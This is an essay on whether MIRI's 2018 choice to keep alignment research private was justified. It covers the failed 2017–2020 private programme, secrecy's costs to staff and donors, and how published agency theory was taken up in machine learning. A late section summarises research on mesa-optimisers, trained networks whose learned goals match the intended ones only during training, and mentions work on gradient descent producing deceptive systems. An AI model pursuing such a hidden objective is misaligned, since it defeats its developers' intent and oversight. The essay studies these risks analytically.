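# Whether deep-learning progress since 2018 vindicated or undercut secrecy in AI alignment research

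## The 2018 decision to keep alignment research private, and how to judge it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private, partly because it feared that ideas meant to make AI safer might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Since then, the most capable AI systems have come mainly from larger training runs, more data and engineering, rather than from the kind of theory MIRI studied. This is relevant to whether the secrecy made sense, but less directly than it may seem.

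Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Capabilities are what a system can do, whatever its goals. The two overlap in practice, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to its owner, and a good theory of how minds pursue goals might help someone build a mind. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, and MIRI worried that some alignment research might qualify.

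### What MIRI studied, and how developers build AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals.

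MIRI wanted a formal account of good reasoning for AI systems that act in the real world. Such a system is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has no complete set of rules describing it. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work toward conflicting goals. A program that plays Go, by contrast, reasons about a small board that is separate from the program and fully described by the game's rules. One result of this research was logical induction, a method that can in principle assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

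Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the purpose of such work as "deconfusion" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which also announced the privacy policy. By deconfusion he meant making a topic clear enough that people can think about it without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which muddled even the best mathematicians of 1700 when they asked what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. Students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares was excited about logical induction, which he did not expect engineers to use, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of the subject.

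Mainstream AI developers instead train neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed the network examples and compute a "loss", which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. They then work out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and shift every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the parameters θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step an enormous number of times. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text.

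Developers can improve the result by scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters. They can also raise algorithmic efficiency, so that the same performance takes less computation. Nobody has to define a goal, a belief or an agent in this process, and the finished network consists of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. This troubled MIRI, where Soares thought that a general AI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made the systems of that time much more robust.

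### The policy and the reasons for it

MIRI called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares wrote that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. MIRI would usually make that decision because it expected a specific safety benefit from release. The policy was mainly meant to keep a newer line of work secret, which included a search for alternatives to gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start.

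MIRI continued to publish some of its research. Its *2018 in review* (2019) lists dozens of public posts and papers on agent foundations, including "Embedded Agency", Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's long introduction to the whole agenda. But more of the year's research stayed private than Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations work, had expected. He had forecast progress in five areas, and the published work fell short of his forecast in three. MIRI warned readers not to judge its overall progress by this comparison, leaving outsiders with no way to measure that progress.

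Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.
- Half-formed ideas would do outsiders little good. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.
- Researchers would reach the important insights faster if they did not have to write expositions or defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
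- Insights from deconfusion might lead to insights about capabilities, and researchers could think more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even where such a worry proved silly, it helped to examine it after telling colleagues and before telling the world.

Progress in deep learning is direct evidence only about the worry over capabilities. If every frontier model to date owed nothing to the theory of agency, that would count against the idea that the theory was dangerous. It would not refute the other arguments for secrecy, which were that papers take a long time to write, that rough notes don't help strangers, and that people think less well in front of an audience. To test those arguments, one would look at what MIRI's researchers produced in private. Soares's evidence on this point was slight. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they held back from certain ideas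 when working in public and brainstormed more widely at closed retreats, but he did not compare the ideas produced in each setting.

Still, the fear mattered more than its place as one of five reasons suggests, because two of the others depend on it. Privacy would free researchers' thinking because they had been holding back for fear of what their ideas might lead to, and the option of deciding later is worth much less if none of the unpublished work could do harm. Soares himself did not treat focus as a major consideration on its own. A MIRI employee, commenting years later under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, gave fear of accelerating progress towards superintelligence as the reason for the policy and mentioned no other. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, a news report from the time, gave the same explanation. If the record refutes the fear, it also weakens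 the arguments from free thinking and deciding later, but it does not affect those from the hurry, the distraction of writing and the uselessness of rough drafts.

### Two analogies and a concession

Soares described two ways MIRI's work could turn out, illustrating each with an analogy from mathematics. He did not claim to know that the work was dangerous.

Interval arithmetic illustrates the harmless case. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so calculations pick up small rounding errors. Where an ordinary program might give the square root of 2 as 1.41421, interval arithmetic returns a lower and an upper bound, say 1.41421 and 1.41422, and guarantees that the true answer lies between them. Devising it takes careful thought, but someone who discovered it would run no risk of speeding up matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing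 time. If alignment theory is like this, Soares wrote, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible once it is clear enough to communicate.

Probability theory shows how a theory can contribute to new capabilities indirectly. Knowing it is not enough to recognize pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a network that does so while hardly thinking about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to how people arrived at machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. A theory of alignable AI might likewise lead to new capabilities by a route that nobody could trace in advance. Soares found this "quite plausible" and concluded that MIRI should release results cautiously, perhaps after very long delays.

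The second analogy is hard to test. A theory that worked like probability theory would have its effect slowly and through many people's work, so eight years without visible influence is roughly what one would expect whether the theory was harmless or just slow to have an effect. Soares conceded that a slow influence matters only if there is time for it to operate. If deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, then MIRI's ideas would have little chance to affect capabilities, and most of their effect would come from direct use in making deep-learning systems safer. He declined to rely on this because people at MIRI disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI would arrive soon.

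Their views later moved towards the case he had set aside. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years away. Bourgon reports in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led some of them to think it more likely that AGI would need few or no further algorithmic advances.

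In the 2018 post, Soares also wrote that, as far as he could tell, people did not need coherent concepts of optimisation or of aiming a system at a target to "hill-climb" their way to AGI by keeping whatever small changes scored better. Natural selection had produced human intelligence without such concepts. The success of large training runs therefore does not contradict anything he wrote. He feared that theory might get people to powerful AI sooner, which could be true even if they could get there without it. Evidence against this fear has to show that people do not use such theory when it is available, or that it does not help.

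### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, who could no longer try working with it on shared problems. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights, and MIRI would get less criticism and advice from them. Donors would have less information for judging its work. Keeping secrets would also take effort and lose MIRI some goodwill. MIRI hoped to offset part of the damage to hiring, and Soares was not very worried about slowing others down, because he saw few signs that outsiders were getting much from the work. He wrote that MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full.

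He also acknowledged that late release gives others less time to build on a result and makes duplicated work more likely. He did not mention that secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning from failed research. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* claims that for some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what the institute tried, what failed, or why.

Soares predicted that secrecy would, on balance, speed up MIRI's research considerably. By December 2020 he judged that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", though secrecy may not have been the cause.

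### Four questions for any piece of research

The same four questions apply to each case of withheld or published alignment research. Was this kind of knowledge on the path to frontier capabilities? Did anyone use it? How much sooner did any advance come as a result? What was lost by withholding it, or would have been lost if it had been withheld?

*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, an essay on whether interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) might speed up AI, distinguishes two ways that research can advance capabilities. Some findings improve systems within the existing approach, for instance by suggesting small changes to a network's design, while others open up a new approach. MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, so any danger lay mostly in the second kind. The history of deep learning can show that such theory contributed little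 to the systems that were built, but it is much weaker evidence about an approach that nobody outside MIRI had the chance to try.

It is hard to tell whether outsiders would have used the secret work, since they had no access to it. The closest substitute is to check whether they used the work MIRI did publish on similar subjects. This comparison is probably biased towards finding the secret work harmless, because MIRI had more reason to withhold whatever looked dangerous. MIRI described its public results for 2018 as interesting but not groundbreaking.

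The timing question calls for a comparison with a world in which the work never appeared. The counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner a capability arrived than it would have in that world. Suppose an idea raises the rate of progress by 5%, and others would have found it 12 months later anyway. During those 12 months the field covers 12.6 months' worth of progress at the old pace. After that both worlds have the idea and move at the same rate, so the gain stops growing:

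0.05 × 12 months = 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

The calculation is rough because it assumes that the idea adds a fixed percentage and that a lead does not compound. But it shows that the delay before rediscovery matters as much as the size of the improvement. An idea that others would have found in two months gains three days, while one that would have taken them ten years gains six months.

Soares drew a similar lesson in *A note about differential technological development*. He argued that unusual research is less likely to shorten the time to AGI but may shorten it a lot if it does, whereas someone else will probably reach a mainstream result within months or a few years. Suppose a theory has a 2% chance of producing an idea that would speed progress by 20% and that nobody else would find for ten years. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.20 × 120 months, or 0.48 months, close to that of the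 certain 5% improvement above. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a theory that is unlikely to be influential is not necessarily safe to publish.

Paul Christiano has applied this reasoning to his own work. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs people prefer. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called this a wild guess, and he was estimating the harm done by his own work.

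Discounting for rediscovery has critics. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists as a "dangerous argument" the claim that advancing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same. If five groups each assume that another would publish within weeks, each can count its own contribution as nearly nothing, although together they produced the whole advance. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects, such as the new money and competitors that a striking product attracts to the field.

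Even a short speed-up can matter. Soares's note describes a simplified world in which some alignment research has to be done in sequence and takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away in that world, losing two years is fatal, and extra research done in parallel can't make up for it. How much weight to give a few weeks depends on whether one thinks alignment has that kind of bottleneck.

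### The decision and its outcome

MIRI's 2018 decision to withhold its research should be judged by how likely the danger should have seemed at the time, how bad it would have been, and how much harm secrecy seemed likely to do. The decision could still have been right even if the withheld ideas turn out to have been harmless, just as insuring a house is reasonable even if it never burns down. One reason for caution was that MIRI could release a result later but could not make a published result secret again.

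The outcome still matters because it should change what people do next. Uncertainty in 2018 was a reason to hold a result until the uncertainty shrank, but that reason weakens each year as evidence comes in, so keeping the same notes private in 2026 needs its own justification. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences of such secrecy. It did generate some data, but from a single institute with no comparison group, and much of the relevant material is still private.

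## MIRI's private research programme, 2017 to 2020

MIRI began withholding results well before it announced that it would. Its *2017 in review* (2018) dates the change to early 2017. That year the institute took up new projects built around programming and experiments, and these were the core of what it kept private. Outsiders know the projects' general aims, some of the tools, roughly what the institute spent, and how its leaders felt about progress at the end of each year, but not what the software did.

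### What MIRI was trying to build

The projects grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had started a forerunner of the work around 2015. Soares described three themes in 2018 but declined to give technical details.

The most ambitious theme was finding new foundations for optimisation, which here means searching among possibilities for one that scores well. Gradient descent works on a huge range of problems because it needs little more than a measure of error and its slope. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could also understand.

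Soares gave recruits the sample question of whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. He worried that a trained system might contain a search process with a goal of its own. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction but produced people with other goals, who use birth control. A reliable limit might help a designer rule out such search processes.

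The second theme was to find parts of cognition that could be very transparent. Soares wanted to avoid "good old-fashioned AI", the earlier approach of writing thinking out as explicit symbols and rules, but keep some contact with the kind of processing in neural networks, where a single number usually stands for nothing in particular. He did not say which parts of cognition he had in mind. The third theme was to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment. He did not name those problems either.

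MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language whose programs consist mainly of mathematical functions. Its researchers often thought about that code in terms of type theory. A type is a label such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the compiler rejects a program whose parts do not fit together. In more powerful systems with dependent types, a type can also describe a property of a value. A programmer can declare that joining a list of length m to a list of length n gives a list of length m + n, and the program will compile only if that is true. Soares told applicants to expect this kind of feedback, such as whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof.

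He mentioned one specific result, a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem of how a system can justify trusting a successor that reasons much as it does. He said he had found it while working mainly on the new projects. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but it had not appeared by the end of 2019.

### Growing budgets and slowing progress

In December 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI 2017). Until then it had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stop there. Its older theoretical work suited only an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers from many backgrounds could help with its newer experiments. MIRI reminded donors that most experiments fail. The first engineers were Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and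 Nick Tarleton, the former lead architect of a search startup.

MIRI also cut back an agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, which it had found less tractable, and the researchers working on it left for other projects. The private programme was therefore further from deep learning than some of the work it displaced.

MIRI received about $5.8 million in donations in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, and about 42% of it was in cryptocurrency. In 2018 it spent the surplus on free workshops for programmers, nine interns and a larger office. It hired three research staff that year, including Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer who wanted to make programming languages both highly reliable and highly efficient. MIRI called its progress "steady and significant" but considerably slower than it would have liked, partly because of the ordinary difficulties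 of writing software.

By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff, with a ninth due in February, for a research team of 20 (MIRI, 2019). Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected. As an example of what was going well, he cited the discovery that three apparently unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of which things come before or above others. He felt less confused each week, but he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions. He still expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

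| Year | MIRI's forecast | Spending, whole institute | MIRI's view of the new projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | just under $2.1 million | very excited (written in late 2018) |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million | steady and significant, but slower than it wanted |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5 million | about $6 million | slower than expected, but steady |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | slightly above $7.4 million | limited; the main project had largely failed |

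MIRI spent about $19 million over the four years. The programme cost at most that much, and probably far less, because the total also covered agent foundations, recruitment, offices and other private research. Spending in 2020 also included moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

### What Soares meant by failure

In its December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that its attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently too difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed.

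Part of the problem was that the research moved slowly. Soares thought AGI might arrive too soon, and alignment was too hard, for work at that pace to be useful. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project. MIRI supported the programme on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022, then made policy and public communication its main priorities.

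In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, recalled a research push of "2020/2021" that he said had been the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing. He called it an ambitious project, involving many people, for a speculative idea that might have been amazing. His remark looks like confirmation, although its dates do not quite match those of the 2017 to 2020 programme.

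Sabien may well have been describing the end of the 2017 programme and dating it a little too late. MIRI's spending and staff peaked in 2020, and the programme had been its largest focus. But MIRI's leaders were already turning away from that work by December 2020, and Soares had described several ideas, while Sabien described one. Sabien also said that he was giving an employee's opinion and could not speak for Soares or Yudkowsky. It seems best not to count his remark as a second verdict on the same work. The evidence that the 2017 programme failed is Soares's statement, which was less sweeping than "essentially nothing".

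Secrecy makes the failure hard to learn from, because each of Soares's three causes would call for a different response. Another team might reasonably try again if MIRI executed the work poorly, but if the theory was flawed, other researchers should know which assumption to drop. An outside specialist in programming languages or optimisation might have been able to tell these causes apart by reading the code, but MIRI did not publish it.

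### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI argued for privacy partly because its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Soares believed the ideas they had been avoiding in public might include most of the deep ones they were looking for.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has said that MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. By her account, researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who could introduce people with similar projects.

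Some readers of her account thought this made no sense. They argued that MIRI's staff already understood the danger better than almost anyone and would do their best work if they could talk without asking permission. Others replied that military and intelligence organizations routinely restrict information to those who need it, since even trustworthy people sometimes reveal secrets by accident. One added that it may be too late to set up such rules once somebody has found a dangerous secret.

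Taylor answered that the rule hid only who was working on something secret, and that knowing this would tell an outsider almost nothing about how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. This seems right, and the comparison with the military does not answer her point. She also suspected that the rule served to isolate and dominate people, but overly cautious managers might have written the same rule. Another reader wondered whether researchers had preferred silence because it was easier than working out what they could say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

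The benefit Soares described in closed rooms came from a barrier around a group whose members could speak freely to each other. A ban on asking colleagues about their work removes much of that freedom, so his evidence does not help to defend it. MIRI described its management differently in 2019, saying that it kept bureaucracy to a minimum and trusted researchers to form their own views of the problem. Practice may have changed over time or differed between projects.

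The 2020 update also hints that contact between colleagues mattered. During the pandemic, many of the researchers lived near each other in quiet, fairly rural places, and MIRI found that they got feedback faster and changed direction more readily. The biggest change was the decision to move away from the 2017 programme.

### A later project under similar rules

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes such rules in more detail. It is a written dialogue between Kwa and two users of the forum LessWrong, with later contributions from his teammates. Kwa worked on a MIRI project, separate from the one that failed in 2020, from September 2022 to September 2023, full time for the first half and part time after that. His small team, most of whom had little research experience, tried to understand idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares mentored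 them for about one week in six.

Soares would not tell the team most of his specific ideas about how minds work, because he considered them close to capabilities insights. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that good researchers could manage without the ideas, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thought full access would probably have helped.

The rules for sharing caused a second problem. Team members could share their own ideas at their discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the team's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, almost any idea of theirs might owe something to him. Before sharing an idea, they would have had to trace which earlier ideas it came from, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

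The team feared that their way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa came to believe that they had too little evidence for this. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. This is the clearest known example of someone at MIRI losing research time to secrecy, though it concerns months of one person's work and relies on that person's own recollection.

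Kwa's teammates were less critical of the rules. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found them basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa himself blamed the outcome mainly on inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and trouble communicating with him. Soares added that he had been reluctant to mentor the team and had agreed only as a compromise. He also said elsewhere that the team was obliged to use the judgement of its leader, Vivek Hebbar, and that he had tried to make this clear. If so, the team followed a stricter rule than he intended. Confidentiality rules can easily have this effect, since people who are unsure what they may say tend to say less.

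### What donors could and could not judge

Soares had expected secrecy to make fundraising and hiring harder, but neither effect is easy to see in the totals. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. However, it announced the policy only in late November 2018, and cryptocurrency gifts had fallen by $1.2 million after the previous year's boom. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, and about $2 million from others. It also came close to its target of ten new research staff, although it is impossible to know who stayed away because of the policy.

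MIRI's work was already hard to judge before most of it became private. When Open Philanthropy awarded the institute $3.75 million over three years, it explained that at the time of its previous grant, in 2016, it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality of the research difficult to evaluate. With the move to secrecy, most of the evidence that might have helped was no longer available.

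Smaller donors had to rely on trust. One reviewer of AI safety charities argued in late 2019 that donors should not pay for work merely because the researchers call it good. From outside, a team doing good secret work would look the same as one that had nothing to publish or enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets. A defender of MIRI replied that few outsiders had checked its work even when it was public. He gave considerable weight to its candid annual reports, and feared that without them he might learn years later that the research had long been doomed. About a year later, MIRI reported that the research had failed. Its annual reports had grown steadily less confident, which gave donors some warning, but nobody outside could have used them to predict the failure or help avoid it.

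In 2025, a commenter asked MIRI to list its outputs and budgets, and suggested giving just the hours of work and the general type of project for work too dangerous to describe. Sabien replied that MIRI published no exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. He accepted that donors who wanted a clearly defined product should give MIRI less. The danger of the research therefore does not fully explain why outsiders know so little about it.

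### Does failure mean the work was safe to publish?

If the programme failed, that is some evidence, but not proof, that publishing it would have done no harm. Kwa reasoned this way about his own project. The team had been stuck for a year, so he thought its ideas were probably not very dangerous, and he had become less worried about sharing them. This is sensible as a rough guide, because a team that had found a powerful new way to build AI would probably have noticed.

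But a project might fall far short of MIRI's goal and still contain something useful to a company that wants better products. MIRI needed a complete foundation on which people could safely build very powerful systems, whereas such a company can use a single component and ignore the rest.

How reassuring the failure is depends on its cause. A flawed theory would probably be of little use to others. If MIRI had a sound idea but implemented it badly, a laboratory with many more engineers might succeed where 20 researchers had not. If the domain was inherently difficult, the risk falls somewhere in between, because more people and computers overcome only some difficulties. Soares could not say which cause applied, so his statement does not settle how dangerous the work was.

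Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the programme contained an idea that could speed up AI. Suppose also that it would have failed as an alignment project 95% of the time without such an idea, and 60% of the time with one. Then the chance that it contained the idea, given that it failed, is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066, or about 7%.

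Failure lowers the probability, but not by much if most attempts at alignment were going to fail anyway.

The stated aims of the programme are better evidence that it was harmless. Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. Those are the properties that would lead a company to adopt a new method. He did not expect the algorithms to pick out pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would find the work of only academic interest. A slow but transparent optimiser written in Haskell would have been a poor substitute for methods that already ran well on specialised chips.

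This argument also has limits, because even though MIRI was not aiming for efficiency, other people could have made a working method faster. MIRI wanted its method to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, for some of the same reasons. A second general-purpose way to train AI would have been a major discovery even if the first version ran slowly. Kmett did care about efficiency, but in programming languages rather than learning algorithms.

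The danger lay mostly in the programme's most ambitious goal, which MIRI never reached, as far as outsiders can tell. Some smaller idea might still have been useful to others. Soares has since said he thinks it merely possible that he has ideas that could speed up capabilities if he worked on them, and that most ideas don't work. On the public evidence of its aims and reported results, the withheld work was probably not dangerous, though this judgement was made without seeing the work itself.

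In 2018 Soares wrote that one advantage of the policy was that MIRI could later choose to share a finding only with selected groups, such as other safety teams that kept their research private. A few such readers could have examined why the work failed and whether any of it was dangerous. The case for letting them do so became stronger in December 2020, when MIRI's leaders stopped relying on the work.

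## Published theory of agency and its uptake in machine learning

MIRI's published work can serve as a proxy for the work it withheld because the two share authors and questions. The private programme began with the ideas of Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Soares co-wrote the published work on logical induction and functional decision theory, Yudkowsky co-wrote the latter, and Fallenstein co-wrote the work on reflective oracles. Soares called the private work "quite contiguous" with the older theory, and he told possible recruits that if logical inductors or functional decision theory didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. If machine-learning researchers had used the public results to build better systems, there would be good reason to worry that they could do the same with the private ones.

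In 2018 Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were using neither logical induction nor functional decision theory. The two clearest exceptions since then are partial and come from one research team at Google.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory works well for facts that one has to observe, such as how a coin landed, but badly for facts that one could work out by thinking. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas someone who has not done the calculation would rather give it a probability of 10%.

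Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave a theory in which a reasoner can sensibly assign a mathematical sentence a probability of 10%. They treat probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner updates its prices, trying to make them accurate before the prover reaches each sentence.

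A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines exploitation in terms of what the trader's holdings would be worth each day under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the proofs so far still allow. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit over time but no upper limit.

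If the price of a sentence swings forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents, a trader can repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. The trader makes at least 20 cents per swing and, because it never holds more than one share, can never be more than 40 cents down. Its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for every sentence must settle down. A similar argument applies to the digits of π. If the price of "the nth digit is a 7" kept dropping to 5 cents, a trader could buy a share each time and gain about 5 cents on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits.

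Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, caps what each can lose, and merges them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list.
2. It searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.
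3. It adopts those prices.

The merged trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar in total. If any single efficient trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

Every step takes a finite amount of computation, so the algorithm is computable, but it is useless in practice. The second step tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it checks every possible combination of true and false for the sentences in the trade. For 300 sentences there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A cleverer search might need less computation, but *Logical Induction* also proves that no computable rule can determine how long to wait before the price of a provable sentence comes close to $1. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible. The paper describes its algorithm as "theoretically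 interesting but ultimately impractical".

A company building AI systems could not have run this algorithm on anything of interest. The algorithm also does not determine which questions are worth thinking about, which a reasoner with limited time most needs to know. At best, a company might have used the idea of exploitable prices to test how sensible a model's confidence in unproved mathematical statements is. For that, it would have needed to replace the full list of traders with a small set that took little compute to run, and the theory does not supply one.

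### Decision theory, embedded agency and learned optimisation

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, is about agents whose decision process also runs elsewhere in the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect. Each copy scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Under causal decision theory, the orthodox view, each copy should treat the other's choice as beyond its influence, and so defect. Under functional decision theory, each copy should choose as though it were setting the output of the procedure they both run, and so cooperate.

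To follow this advice, an agent has to work out what would have happened if a fixed program had returned something it does not return. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of such "logical counterfactuals". A builder could use the theory to judge whether an agent chose well but not to compute the choice. Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" offered builders even less, since it is an informal survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. An engineer might use it as a checklist of ways textbook models of agents go wrong.

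One public work, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), was much closer to deep learning. MIRI supported the research, which came out in June 2019, after the institute had announced its privacy policy. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything. Gradient descent is one, because it searches for good parameters. If it produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a "mesa-optimiser" ("mesa" being the proposed opposite of "meta"), and no programmer wrote its objective.

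The danger is that this objective matches the intended one only during training. Suppose a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the task of closing this gap "inner alignment".

This work gave developers a failure to look for. Its discussion of which tasks and training methods favour internal search could also have given hints to someone who wanted a network to plan. But the work described these conditions as "very poorly understood", and its examples included networks, such as TreeQN, that other researchers had already designed to plan.

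### A borrowed name in a language model

Much of the visible follow-up to these ideas is in alignment research. The 2020 work that MIRI listed includes an essay by Hubinger clarifying the terminology of inner alignment, a piece on whether gradient descent produces deceptive systems by a researcher he mentored, and a piece by Demski that can be read as an explanation of logical induction. This suggests that the ideas were useful to people working on the same problems, but it is not evidence that they made any model more capable.

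One of the terms did reach people who build language models. A language model can often pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. To see how, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next value in artificial sequences. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they reported that the trained networks ran something like their own gradient descent, fitting a simple model to the sequence so far. They called this process a mesa-optimiser, citing Hubinger and colleagues for the term.

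They then designed a network component, the "mesa-layer", that does the fitting in one step. From the earlier items in a sequence the network computes inputs kᵢ and targets vᵢ, and the layer finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + a penalty for large entries in Φ.

This is least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. The first version was too slow for large models because it could not process a sequence in parallel. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a parallel version and used it to train language models with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion fragments of text. These models predicted text better than other recurrent networks, whose memory needs also stay constant as the text gets longer. On tests of finding information in a passage, the largest model scored 41.8%, against 40.5% for the next-best recurrent design and 52.3% for an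 ordinary transformer. The new layer also needed more computation when in use.

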